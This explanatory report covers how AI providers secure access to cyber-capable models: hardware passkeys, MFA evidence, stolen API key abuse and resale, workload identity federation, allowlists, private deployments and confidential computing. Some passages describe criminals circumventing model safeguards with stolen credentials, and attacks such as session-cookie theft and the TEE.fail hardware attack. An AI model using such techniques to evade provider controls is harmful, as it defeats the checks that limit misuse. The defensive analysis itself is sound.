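In April, OpenAI gave organisations the alternative of attesting that their single sign-on (SSO) included phishing-resistant authentication. It is unclear whether that option still exists in the same form. OpenAI's current onboarding guide tells organisations to enforce SSO wherever they use Daybreak Red, and says that API access to GPT-6 Cyber is limited by default to approved network addresses. The guide doesn't mention phishing-resistant login or the attestation. In August, OpenAI listed "legal attestations" among its access controls but didn't specify what customers attest to.

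The hardware-key rule still does not cover organisations, which has a rather odd result. OpenAI checks the physical key of a freelance researcher who can normally get only the lower tier, but its published rule for a company with access to the specialised cyber models is to enforce SSO. SSO alone could still rely on a password and a text message.

### What studies have measured

The most useful evidence on different kinds of login challenge comes from Google. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google presents an extra challenge when a login looks suspicious, so the researchers could count how often each kind stopped the attacker. Google published these results for three of them:

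| Challenge | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for trusted-access accounts, because someone who wants a model with fewer safeguards will probably target a known security researcher. About a quarter of targeted attacks got past text-message codes. The perfect score for security keys may overstate the protection they give, since people who used them in 2019 had mostly chosen to and were probably more careful than average in other ways. The figures for codes may also be too favourable now, because ready-made kits for relaying them have become easier to obtain.

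In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) studied business accounts on the company's login service. They started with accounts that showed suspicious activity, reviewed accounts by hand to establish which ones intruders had taken over, and compared those with and without MFA. They estimated that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. At the latter rate, of every 1,000 accounts with leaked passwords that would be compromised without MFA, about 14 would still be compromised with it.

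Microsoft did not assign MFA at random. Companies that turn it on probably also follow other good security practices, such as removing old accounts, and these may account for some of the benefit. Most attacks on business accounts are crude attempts to guess or reuse passwords, which almost any second factor stops. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence of how well MFA stops a skilled attacker who relays codes.

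In *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it*, the internet company Cloudflare reported that at least 76 of its employees received text messages in 2022 linking to a fake login page, and that three of them entered their passwords. The page was also built to capture a one-time code, but Cloudflare required physical keys, so the attackers could not log in. This was a single incident, reported by a company that sells security products, but it shows that physical keys can block attackers even after employees have given away their passwords.

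None of this evidence concerns accounts at AI companies. OpenAI gave no takeover figures in its April or August announcements, so outsiders can't tell how many approved members had lost control of their accounts before the rule, or whether fewer do now. Hardware keys probably stop almost all phishing of these logins, but how much misuse that prevents depends on how often thieves were getting in this way.

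### What a thief can still do

A passkey protects the login itself. Afterwards, the browser holds a session cookie, which malware on the laptop can copy. A thief can then use the cookie from another machine without needing the passkey. This risk affects any service that keeps people logged in, although *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes it as unique to OpenAI.

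Advanced Account Security limits the damage from a break-in by shortening sessions, sending login alerts and letting the user view and end active sessions. Enrolling also signs the user out everywhere. According to OpenAI, turning on ordinary MFA does not, so a user who turns it on after a break-in may leave the intruder logged in. The user has to log out all devices separately, which can take up to half an hour.

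An attacker can also try to get in through account recovery. Someone who loses every MFA method on an ordinary OpenAI account can contact support, pass a verification process that may take days, and receive a one-time login by email. An attacker with access to the victim's mailbox could try the same thing. At Anthropic, an organisation locked out of its SSO must write from an owner's email address, and staff then verify that the owner controls the organisation. Both companies need a way to let legitimate customers back in, and an impostor can attempt any such process.

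For trusted individuals, OpenAI has made account recovery much harder to abuse. According to *Advanced Account Security*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, users get recovery keys that each work once, and the account stays locked for 48 hours after they enter one. The delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice. Support staff cannot reset the login or remove the setting, so a thief cannot get in by impersonating the owner on the phone.

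MFA does not stop misuse by the account's rightful owner. Yubico argues that hardware keys disrupt the trade in compromised accounts because criminals can't copy the credential and resell it. That is plausible for stolen accounts, but an approved member who wants to sell access can mail the buyer the key and PIN, or run the buyer's requests personally.

Nor does a passkey protect API credentials, which programs use without logging in.

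### Taking the customer's word

Anthropic relies on self-attestation for an organisation's MFA, and its published requirements don't describe any inspection of the customer's login system. The Console does, however, check API-key settings, and keeps a workspace inactive until they meet the tier's rule.

MFA is harder to check from outside the customer's organization. With SSO, the customer's own server sends the provider a signed message that an employee has logged in, which can include the method used. A server that is badly configured, or deliberately set up to send false reports, could report a passkey login that never happened. OpenAI can check a freelancer's key because the freelancer registers it directly with OpenAI.

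Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than lies. A company might give passkeys to all its employees and sign the declaration, but forget a group of contractors who still log in with codes sent by text message. The declaration would then be false, and a thief could get in by compromising just one of those contractors' accounts.

A declaration still has some value because it makes a named customer responsible and gives the provider grounds to end access if the claim proves false. It may also prompt a security team to fix its login system before an executive signs. The published rules don't show how many declarations are accurate, so "phishing-resistant MFA" in a compliance table may mean a tested control or only a promise.

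A provider could ask for more without taking over its customers' logins. It could request an auditor's report on the SSO settings or require each approved user to register a key directly with the provider. The second option would work better, but it would be a nuisance for a company with hundreds of approved staff and would create a second set of credentials to cancel when people leave.

### Lost keys and shared teams

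The rule that keeps impostors out can also lock out the account's owner. A user who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. Even with a recovery key, the 48-hour wait is long for someone investigating a live attack. A spare key kept somewhere else is a practical solution. OpenAI recommends having a spare but does not require it.

Forrester also objects to the cost of buying, shipping and replacing keys, and says they are difficult to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. It adds that keys may be hard to obtain in some countries, which would exclude researchers there from the stronger models.

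OpenAI and Yubico have partly answered the objections about cost and supply, though not the difficulty some people have handling a small key. They sell a pair of keys for $68, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. In September Yubico extended the offer to ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico. Users may buy other brands if OpenAI can verify the model, but it currently rejects two made by TrustKey. Only one hardware key is compulsory, so an individual can spend less than the price of the pair.

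As an alternative, Forrester suggests combining software passkeys that stay on one device with synchronisation through a password manager and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. These ideas conflict somewhat, because a passkey that synchronises does not stay on one device. Either kind would defeat a fake login page, which for most business customers would be a large improvement on codes sent by text message. For the few people with access to the most permissive models, the extra protection against copying seems worth $68.

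Mandatory multi-factor authentication makes it harder to share an account. Three researchers who use one login would each need a registered key, or would have to pass one around. That difficulty is partly desirable, since OpenAI verified only one of them. A team that works together should apply as an organisation and give each person a login.

People who fall between the two routes may have the most trouble. Advanced Account Security is unavailable on enterprise-managed accounts. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who hold individual Daybreak access must still meet the hardware-key rule, even though the setting may not appear on their accounts. OpenAI tells them to contact support. If an employer takes over management of an employee's account, OpenAI may disable the setting. The employee can then lose Daybreak access and may have to apply again through the employer.

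## How does software prove its identity when no person logs in?

Most programs that call a model run with nobody present to use a passkey, and Forrester objects that hardware keys suit them poorly. If every request required the key, the program would stop until an employee arrived, which could cause outages and delay emergency work. If an employee used the key only once, the program would have to store another credential, which a thief could steal.

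### What thieves have done with stolen credentials

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025, it named four defendants from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

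Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly, got around the safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The announcement doesn't give the number of affected customers. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a resale service with more than 3,500 users, but the figure may be wrong because suspected members were writing to the lawyers to blame each other.

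The documented harm in the 2026 cases is mostly financial. A team of three developers in Mexico usually paid about $180 a month for Google's AI services, but in February someone stole their key and ran up about $82,000 in two days (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). In March a thief took a key from the AI evaluator METR and over three weeks used about $600,000 in free credits from the model's developer (METR, 2026). Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which criminals used stolen credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them.

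METR didn't notice for three weeks because its evaluations normally use a great deal of computing and produce many odd errors. It also got these credits for free, so it received no bill that might have alerted it. An ordinary company would probably have noticed sooner, though perhaps only at the end of the billing month.

Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices. According to Unit 42, many buyers are developers who want cheap access to a model, but rivals can also use these services to train their own models on the answers. Resale defeats the provider's vetting because the buyers are anonymous and the provider has checked only the hospital or bank that owns the key.

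Some credential thefts lead to harmful use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and said some instances involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. Anthropic gave no count, and it was explaining why it wanted to retain customers' data. Okta and Unit 42 both sell protection against credential theft. The individual cases are convincing despite these interests, but they can't show how common such thefts are or how often a thief wants a model for an attack rather than for resale.

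The customer usually bears the loss. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money, and Google reportedly offered the Mexican team no reduction. OpenAI holds customers in its cyber programme responsible for all activity under their approved credentials.

### Personal, workspace and service-account keys

A personal key belongs to one employee and shows whose access a program is using. The company can cancel the key when that employee leaves, but doing so breaks any program that depends on it.

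A workspace key belongs to part of a company's account. If several programs share one, the usage records show the workspace but not which program sent a request. The key can easily remain active after the employee who created it leaves. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to sign a member out everywhere, but Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) notes that this leaves API keys active. When a company dismisses an engineer, an administrator therefore has to find and revoke any keys the engineer created separately.

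A service account is an identity for a program. At Anthropic it has a name and permissions but no email address, password or Console login. If the bank's contract-summarising program and a code-review program have separate service accounts, an administrator can see what each one did and shut one down without stopping the other.

A service account makes a program easier to identify, but its credential may still be a fixed secret. Google's newer keys for the Gemini API, called authorization keys, are one example. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, each request runs under the identity of the service account the key belongs to. Anyone who copies the key can also send requests under that identity. Anthropic instead uses workload identity federation to issue short-lived tokens for its service accounts on demand.

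### How a cloud platform vouches for a program

Suppose the bank's contract program runs on Google Cloud and calls Claude directly from Anthropic. Google already knows which program is running on which of its machines, and federation lets Anthropic rely on that knowledge. The bank's administrator first sets up three things in Anthropic's Console:

- an issuer, which tells Anthropic to trust identity statements signed by Google
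- a service account for the contract program
- a rule that connects them, naming the Google identity that may use this service account, the workspace it may use and how long each token lasts

Then, each time the program needs access:

1. The program asks Google Cloud for an identity token. Google signs a short statement that names the program's Google account and says when the statement expires.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule it wants to use.
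3. Anthropic checks the signature with Google's public keys, which shows that Google issued the statement and nobody has altered it.
4. Anthropic checks the statement against the rule. Google signs statements for all its customers' programs, so a stranger's program can present a genuine signature too. It fails here because its statement names a different account.
5. Anthropic returns an access token. The program sends this token with its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

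With workload identity federation (WIF), the bank never has to store an Anthropic key, so a developer can't accidentally publish one. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains that Google needs no extra configuration. WIF also works with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, GitHub's automated jobs and some companies' own identity systems.

Anthropic's tokens last one hour by default, and customers can choose any lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. A token can't last more than twice the time left on the identity statement, though every token lasts at least a minute. If Google's statement expires in ten minutes, Anthropic's token lasts at most twenty. OpenAI has stricter limits. According to its *Workload identity token exchange*, tokens last at most one hour and can't outlast the statement, so the same program would get a token that lasts at most ten minutes.

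Because each token is short-lived, the program depends on the exchange to keep running. Anthropic's software tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If renewal still fails with 30 seconds left, the program gets an error. A long failure at the bank's identity provider would therefore stop the contract program even if Claude was working normally, which would not happen with a fixed key.

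### How long a leaked credential stays usable

If a credential leaks at a random point in its lifetime, it stays usable for half that lifetime on average, so a seven-day key would work for another 3.5 days and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes.

| Credential | Usable after a leak, on average | Usable after a leak, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Key without expiry | Until someone revokes it | Until someone revokes it |
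| Seven-day key | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 24-hour token | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

The METR theft, in which the thief used about $29,000 of credits a day, gives a rough idea of what this is worth. At that rate, 3.5 days would have cost about $100,000, and 30 minutes about $600. A seven-day key would probably not have reduced the Mexican team's loss, which took only two days, because a seven-day key that leaks at a random moment has about a 71% chance of lasting that long.

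The thief also has to find the credential before it expires. If a developer publishes one by mistake and a criminal notices two hours later, a one-hour token will have expired, but a seven-day key will still work about 99% of the time. Credentials often sit unnoticed in old files and code, so whether they expire before they are found may matter more than the average.

But leaks don't really happen at random moments. A developer may paste a new key into public code on the day it is created, which gives a thief almost the full seven days to use it. The calculation also leaves out how much damage someone can do in half an hour. Thirty minutes of access is worth little to a reseller, but it might be enough for a thief who wants one working attack from a model with loosened safeguards.

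### What short-lived tokens leave exposed

The averages apply when a thief copies one credential and leaves. A thief who controls the machine where the program runs can keep requesting new tokens, because the cloud platform confirms the identity of whatever is running there. The intruder at METR had lasting access to the machine as well as the key. Hourly tokens would probably have limited how long the intruder could use a stolen credential elsewhere, but the intruder could have kept getting new ones through the machine until METR discovered the intrusion.

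Stealing the cloud identity has much the same effect. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the statements. In August, Business Standard (2026) reported a case where attackers used a stolen cloud identity to get AI access at the victim's expense. A company that moves to federation still has to protect its cloud accounts, because an intruder there may now reach its AI accounts too.

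Careless configuration can undo much of the benefit. If the bank's rule accepts any program in its cloud account, an intern's test program can get the same access as the contract program. OpenAI reduces this risk a little by rejecting conditions that consist only of a wildcard, which would match anything, and by issuing a token only when exactly one of the customer's rules fits.

If a company switches to federation but leaves an old API key in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses the key without warning. The company may think its program uses hourly tokens when it is still sending a key that never expires. Anthropic tells customers to remove the old key everywhere, check which credential the program is using and then revoke the key. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead uses federation first if the customer has configured it.

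Some fixed keys are hard to eliminate. OpenAI doesn't accept federated tokens for its Admin API, which programs use to manage a customer's organisation, so a company that automates this work must still store an admin key. Depending on its permissions, that key could be more useful to an intruder than the keys that federation replaces.

### What the main providers require

Most Anthropic customers may still use fixed keys. In the Cyber Verification Program, the rules depend on the tier, and the Defense Access tier currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. This requirement is stronger than a promise to replace keys weekly, because an employee who creates a new key may forget to cancel the old one.

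Anthropic ends long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, but its Console instructions rule out all API keys from that date, presumably including those that last only three hours. Anthropic recommends moving to federation before the deadline.

For both Red Team Access and Specialized Access, Anthropic's help page gives two different rules on API keys. Applicants must declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console instructions require them to turn API keys off. The stricter rule appears to apply to customers who buy directly, because the Console enforces it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* fits this reading, since it tells customers whose requests fail authentication to check their single sign-on session or federated token and doesn't mention an expired key. The weekly rule may cover keys in a company's other workspaces,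 or it may be left over from an earlier version of the programme.

OpenAI offers federation but still uses API keys in Daybreak, its cyber programme. It tells customers to use a key from the project where they have turned on Daybreak, and its onboarding guide sets no maximum lifetime for that key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the default limit on network addresses gives some protection if a key is stolen.

Google changed its rules after security researchers found a design problem. Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys in public web code, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*. Customers had created many of these keys for other Google services. When a customer turned on Gemini in a project, the project's existing keys could start working for Gemini without further warning. Anyone who found a previously fairly harmless key on a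 public page could then use it to run up AI charges and open uploaded files.

On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting keys for the Gemini API unless the customer had restricted which services the keys could access. Google also planned to reject all older standard keys from September and replace them with authorization keys. The new keys work only for Gemini by default, and Google says it quickly blocks any leaked keys that its systems detect. Truffle Security considers this the architectural change it had asked for. But the new keys are still secrets that customers must store, and the quick blocking helps only when Google finds the leak.

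Google Cloud supports full identity federation. Its *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* describes how programs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds can obtain short-lived Google credentials.

Microsoft's equivalent is the managed identity, which Azure gives to a program running on its machines. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains that the program can request tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, without storing a long-lived secret. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) thought Microsoft's approach suited large companies better than OpenAI's ID check because it connects to the identity systems they already run.

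| Service | Alternative to an ordinary fixed key | Lifetime | Rule for fixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federated token | 1 hour by default, 24 hours at most | Allowed for most customers; limited or off in the cyber programme |
| OpenAI | Federated token | 1 hour at most | Allowed, including in Daybreak |
| Google, Gemini API | Authorization key | No automatic expiry stated | Unrestricted keys rejected since June; other standard keys due to end in September |
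| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Mythos | Entra token | Typically 1 hour | Customers are to use tokens instead |

### Limits on where and how a credential works

An IP allowlist is a list of network addresses from which the provider will accept a customer's requests. If the bank lists only its own servers, a thief who copies the bank's key and uses it from another network gets an error. OpenAI lets customers set a list for a whole organisation or a single project, and federated tokens must pass the same check. In November 2026, Anthropic released a version in beta that customers can set up themselves.

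Allowlists are probably the best quick protection for a company that can't give up fixed keys yet, because they make a copied key useless to most resellers. They don't stop an intruder who sends requests through the company's own servers. OpenAI's list covers only API requests, so someone with an administrator's password can still log in to the website. The list has to include every address the company might need in an emergency, and OpenAI's *IP allowlist* warns customers to check their disaster-recovery routes before turning the list on. Small firms whose staff work from home or travel may have no fixed addresses to list.

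OpenAI customers can require a certificate, a digital identity document with its own private key, in addition to the API key or token. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the company then rejects requests that lack an accepted certificate. A thief who has only the API key cannot use it, but one who controls the machine may be able to use both the key and the certificate.

Separate workspaces limit what a stolen credential can reach. Anthropic and OpenAI both won't turn on their cyber programmes in a customer's default workspace or project, where everyday programs tend to run. A key stolen from the marketing department's chatbot therefore doesn't give a thief the looser safeguards that the company's penetration testers have. When a thief entered a METR researcher's machine, the stolen key likewise worked only for models that anyone could buy, because the researcher had no access to unreleased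 models or to models without safeguards. In May, METR learned that hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were targeting it, but it found no sign that they had obtained any non-public data.

Spending limits restrict how much a thief can use but, like rate limits, still allow a few harmful requests. Unit 42 says many providers set no limit by default, to avoid interrupting customers' work. No limit was available for keys like METR's at the time, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Intruders who take over a developer's account may be able to remove the limits and turn off the alerts. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions cases where charges exceeded a usage cap, so a cap may not always stop further charges.

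Anthropic's two higher tiers add conditions on the customer's network and equipment. Outbound network controls restrict where a company's machines may send data, which makes it harder for malicious software to send a stolen token to an attacker. They can also keep an AI agent from contacting systems outside an agreed test. Approved users must work on devices that their organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires those devices to be centrally managed and protected against malware. Anthropic accepts the customer's declaration that these controls are in place, as it does for multi-factor authentication.

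Employees can easily break device rules by accident. METR's key leaked from a personal cloud machine on which a researcher was running AI agents. METR has since clarified its rules on putting its credentials on equipment it doesn't own, and now reviews applications before researchers make them public. A company's network controls and malware protection don't protect a key that an employee copies to a personal machine, but an expiry date or an allowlist still applies because the provider enforces it.

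## What is a bespoke deployment stack, and who controls each part of it?

A bespoke deployment stack is a serving environment that providers and cloud companies arrange for one customer, or one class of customers, in place of the provider's shared service. In the shared service, the provider runs the server that receives access tokens, so it can reject expired ones. Some customers want someone else to control that server, or at least the data passing through it. A defence ministry may not allow its documents to leave its own buildings, and a bank may trust Amazon with its contracts but not a young AI company.

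Sellers call many different arrangements "private", "dedicated" or "isolated". A customer can't learn much from these words, because different organisations can control the weights, the hardware, the encryption keys, the logs and the safeguards.

### Five arrangements compared

The table shows the usual division of control. Individual contracts can differ.

| | Provider's shared service | Model sold through a cloud company, as on Bedrock | Capacity reserved for one customer | Government or disconnected site | Confidential computing |
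|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | Provider | Cloud company | Same as the underlying service | Operator of the site, perhaps only in encrypted form | Host, in encrypted form; readable only inside protected hardware |
| Runs the hardware | Provider or its data-centre supplier | Cloud company | Same | The agency, a contractor or a cloud company | Provider or cloud company |
| Holds the encryption keys | Provider, or the customer for stored data | Cloud company, or the customer for stored data | Same | Usually the agency for its own data | A key server that releases them only to hardware that passes a check |
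| Can see prompts | Provider | Cloud company, within limits it sets | Same | Operator of the site | Only the software inside the protected hardware |
| Keeps logs | Provider and customer | Cloud company and customer | Same | Operator of the site | Depends on the retention terms |
| Operates the safeguards | Provider | Cloud company, partly on the developer's terms | Same | Operator of the site, using what the developer supplied | Automated software, with little or no human access to content |

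Reserved capacity is the least bespoke of the alternatives. The customer pays for a guaranteed amount of processing, so its requests don't compete with everyone else's at busy times. This normally doesn't change who can read the prompts or who runs the safeguards.

Customers can easily overestimate the protection they get from holding their own encryption keys, because the keys don't keep a prompt unreadable while an ordinary server processes it. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company encrypts business data in storage and in transit, and customers can control their own keys. But the server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can work on it, and the text is readable in the server's memory during that time. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap.

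### Bedrock: moving trust from one company to another

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model in accounts that the model's developer, such as Anthropic, can't enter. AWS describes its security as "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff can't reach customers' data either, but AWS makes an exception for detecting abuse. A bank that chooses Bedrock to keep its contracts away from Anthropic therefore has to trust AWS instead.

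The terms of that trust can also change. When Claude Fable 5 became available on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For every earlier model, this data had stayed inside AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, quoted AWS's warning that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". The firm argued that AWS was no longer a neutral broker between customers and model developers, though it acknowledged that the requirement came from Anthropic.

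AWS has since reversed the arrangement. Its current documentation describes the data-sharing setting as a legacy option that shares nothing, and AWS now carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. A bank using Fable 5 on Bedrock would therefore have had to let Anthropic read its contracts in June, but not in December.

Three parties control data retention on Bedrock. The customer chooses the most retention it will accept, the developer sets a minimum for each model, and AWS enforces both. If the bank allows no retention and an employee calls Fable 5, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. The bank's central IT team can prevent other teams from loosening the setting. If the bank lets Bedrock send requests to other Regions (AWS's name for its groups of data centres), AWS stores any retained data in the Region that processed the request.

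The choice of platform can also determine which safeguards are possible. Anthropic limits its cyber programme on Bedrock because the platform can't yet provide the human review of safety flags that the programme requires by default.

For now, the programme is open on Bedrock only to organisations that have an exemption from data retention. Other customers can't join even if they would accept review of their traffic, apparently because Bedrock can't meet the retention condition that the exemption waives. Nobody will review exempt customers' traffic, but they have had extra scrutiny because AWS evaluates each exemption with the model's developer, separately for each account and model. Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its new system for scanning data that customers store themselves.

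A red team that buys through Amazon and has no exemption can instead use Claude Platform on AWS, which offers all three tiers. Anthropic runs the model there, so the team gives up some isolation from Anthropic to use a less restricted model.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory while a program is using it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), from a company that sells software for running such environments, compares a TEE to a digital vault inside the processor. A typical design for a hosted model works like this:

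1. The processor sets aside part of the memory and encrypts it with a key that stays in the chip. An administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. So does the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers.
2. As the environment starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Changing even one line of the software produces a different fingerprint.
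3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is a hardware attestation.
4. A verifier, such as the customer's own software or a key server, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server releases the key to the model's weights. The environment decrypts them inside its protected memory.
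6. The customer's program encrypts its prompt so that only this environment can read it. The model produces an answer, and the environment encrypts the answer before sending it out.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor alone would leave both the weights and the prompt exposed. The GPU needs its own protected memory and attestation, and the connection between the two chips needs encryption. Google Cloud rents machines with these protections. One customer, Vertebrae, processes sensitive work discussions and wanted signed proof that both chips were running in a protected environment.

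An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If an approved program copies every prompt to an outside log, its fingerprint will still match and the check will succeed. So someone the customer trusts must inspect the program, and the customer needs a way to confirm that the inspected version is the one running. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system of this kind that includes tamper-proof software logs for that purpose.

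The same mechanism can hide a customer's prompts from the company that runs the model and a developer's weights from whoever owns the machine. Red Hat describes a design that does both, in which the key that decrypts the weights is released only after a successful mutual check, and the machine's operating system and administrators never see the decrypted model.

Tests of *OpenPcc* on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU suggest that the extra checks needn't slow a model much. For each request, the system added a single-digit percentage to the time the GPU spent on calculations. This figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware. The tests also used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is small enough for one GPU. A frontier model runs across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and protecting those connections could slow the model considerably more.

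### OpenAI's Private Inference

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company had started testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's product page, the service combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customer data while the model runs. The page lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and gives no price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI first presented the wider privacy scheme in September and is now obtaining more confidential-computing capacity, without a date for general release.

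Private Inference goes further than zero data retention, which OpenAI already offers to eligible API customers. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. Private Inference is meant to hide the content from OpenAI even during processing, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

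If the system works as described, neither an OpenAI engineer with full control of the server nor an intruder using that engineer's stolen login could read a law firm's prompt. OpenAI would presumably still know that the firm was a customer, when it sent requests and roughly how much text they contained, since it needs some of this for billing. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to look for misuse and send OpenAI limited signals without the content.

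The customer still has to trust several other parties. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares these clouds with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message. A private AI cloud can't give the same guarantee because the model has to read the text. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems, among others. A flaw in the chip could expose everything, and neither OpenAI nor its customers could fix it on their own.

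Outsiders can't easily judge how much trust Private Inference requires, because OpenAI had not disclosed its technical design when it announced the test. The important unknowns are who checks the attestations, whether outsiders can inspect the approved software, and what information leaves the protected environment. A customer has much stronger protection if it can run the check itself, against software an independent auditor has read, than if OpenAI tells it that the check succeeded.

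According to the essay, Apple, Meta and Google already run private AI clouds for consumer features, including a Meta service that processes WhatsApp messages. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presented the company's research on the technique. The consumer services show that the method works at large scale, but an assistant that summarises chat messages doesn't need the same safeguards as a model that can write working attacks.

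*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates as remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because any change to the software inside the protected environment also changes its fingerprint. If OpenAI discovers a trick that gets past a safeguard, it might write a fix that evening, but the fix would be slow to take effect if every customer had to approve the new version first. Customers could avoid the delay by accepting any version that OpenAI signs, but then they would be back to trusting OpenAI.

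Incidents and appeals are difficult to investigate when the system hides requests from engineers, who normally diagnose a fault by looking at the request that caused it. They have to depend on the customer to share it. An honest customer flagged by mistake will probably do so, but a dishonest one has a strong reason not to.

### Models on the customer's own premises

A disconnected, or air-gapped, deployment has no link to the internet or to the model's developer. Google sells one for its Gemini models as part of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's data centre. Google made the air-gapped version generally available in August 2025, when a version that stays connected to Google was still in preview.

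Here the weights of a proprietary model are in a building that the developer doesn't control. Google and the chip company Nvidia have described confidential computing as the protection, meant to keep the customer's prompts from outsiders and the model from the customer. Keeping the model from the customer is harder, because the customer owns the building, employs the administrators and can open the machines. Controlling the key that unlocks the weights is also difficult. Google could in principle check the hardware at a connected site remotely before releasing the key, but an air-gapped site can't contact Google, so whatever unlocks the weights presumably has to be on site too.

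Physical access is also a known weakness of the technology. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used the attack to undermine Nvidia's attestation for GPUs. Chip makers generally say their designs don't cover physical attacks of this kind.

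That is a reasonable limit for a guarded data centre run by a large cloud company, where few people can touch the machines. It is more worrying in a customer's own server room. A ministry with a Google contract is unlikely to attack the equipment on its premises, but a foreign intelligence service with an agent on the maintenance staff might. At such a site, guards, locks and staff vetting matter at least as much as encryption, and the customer is responsible for most of them.

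Governments can also have a cloud company run a separate cloud for them. In May 2024, Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. The operators of such a cloud hold security clearances, and the agencies' prompts stay inside it. The model in this isolated cloud was fairly old, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public about 14 months earlier.

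### What isolation protects, and what it adds

Separate environments limit how much customer data one break-in can expose. An intruder who gets into one hospital's private deployment won't find other hospitals' prompts there, but might reach many customers' data on a shared service.

Unlike the data, the weights are stored whole at every site, so an intruder who takes a readable copy from the least protected site has the entire model, however well the others are guarded. Using ten separate environments can divide the risk to data by ten, but it also creates ten places from which the same weights could be stolen. Ordinary cloud services multiply the copies too. With one deployment account per developer in each Region, AWS would hold a model sold in a dozen Regions in at least a dozen accounts. A large cloud company may protect each copy very well, but the developer no longer protects them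 itself.

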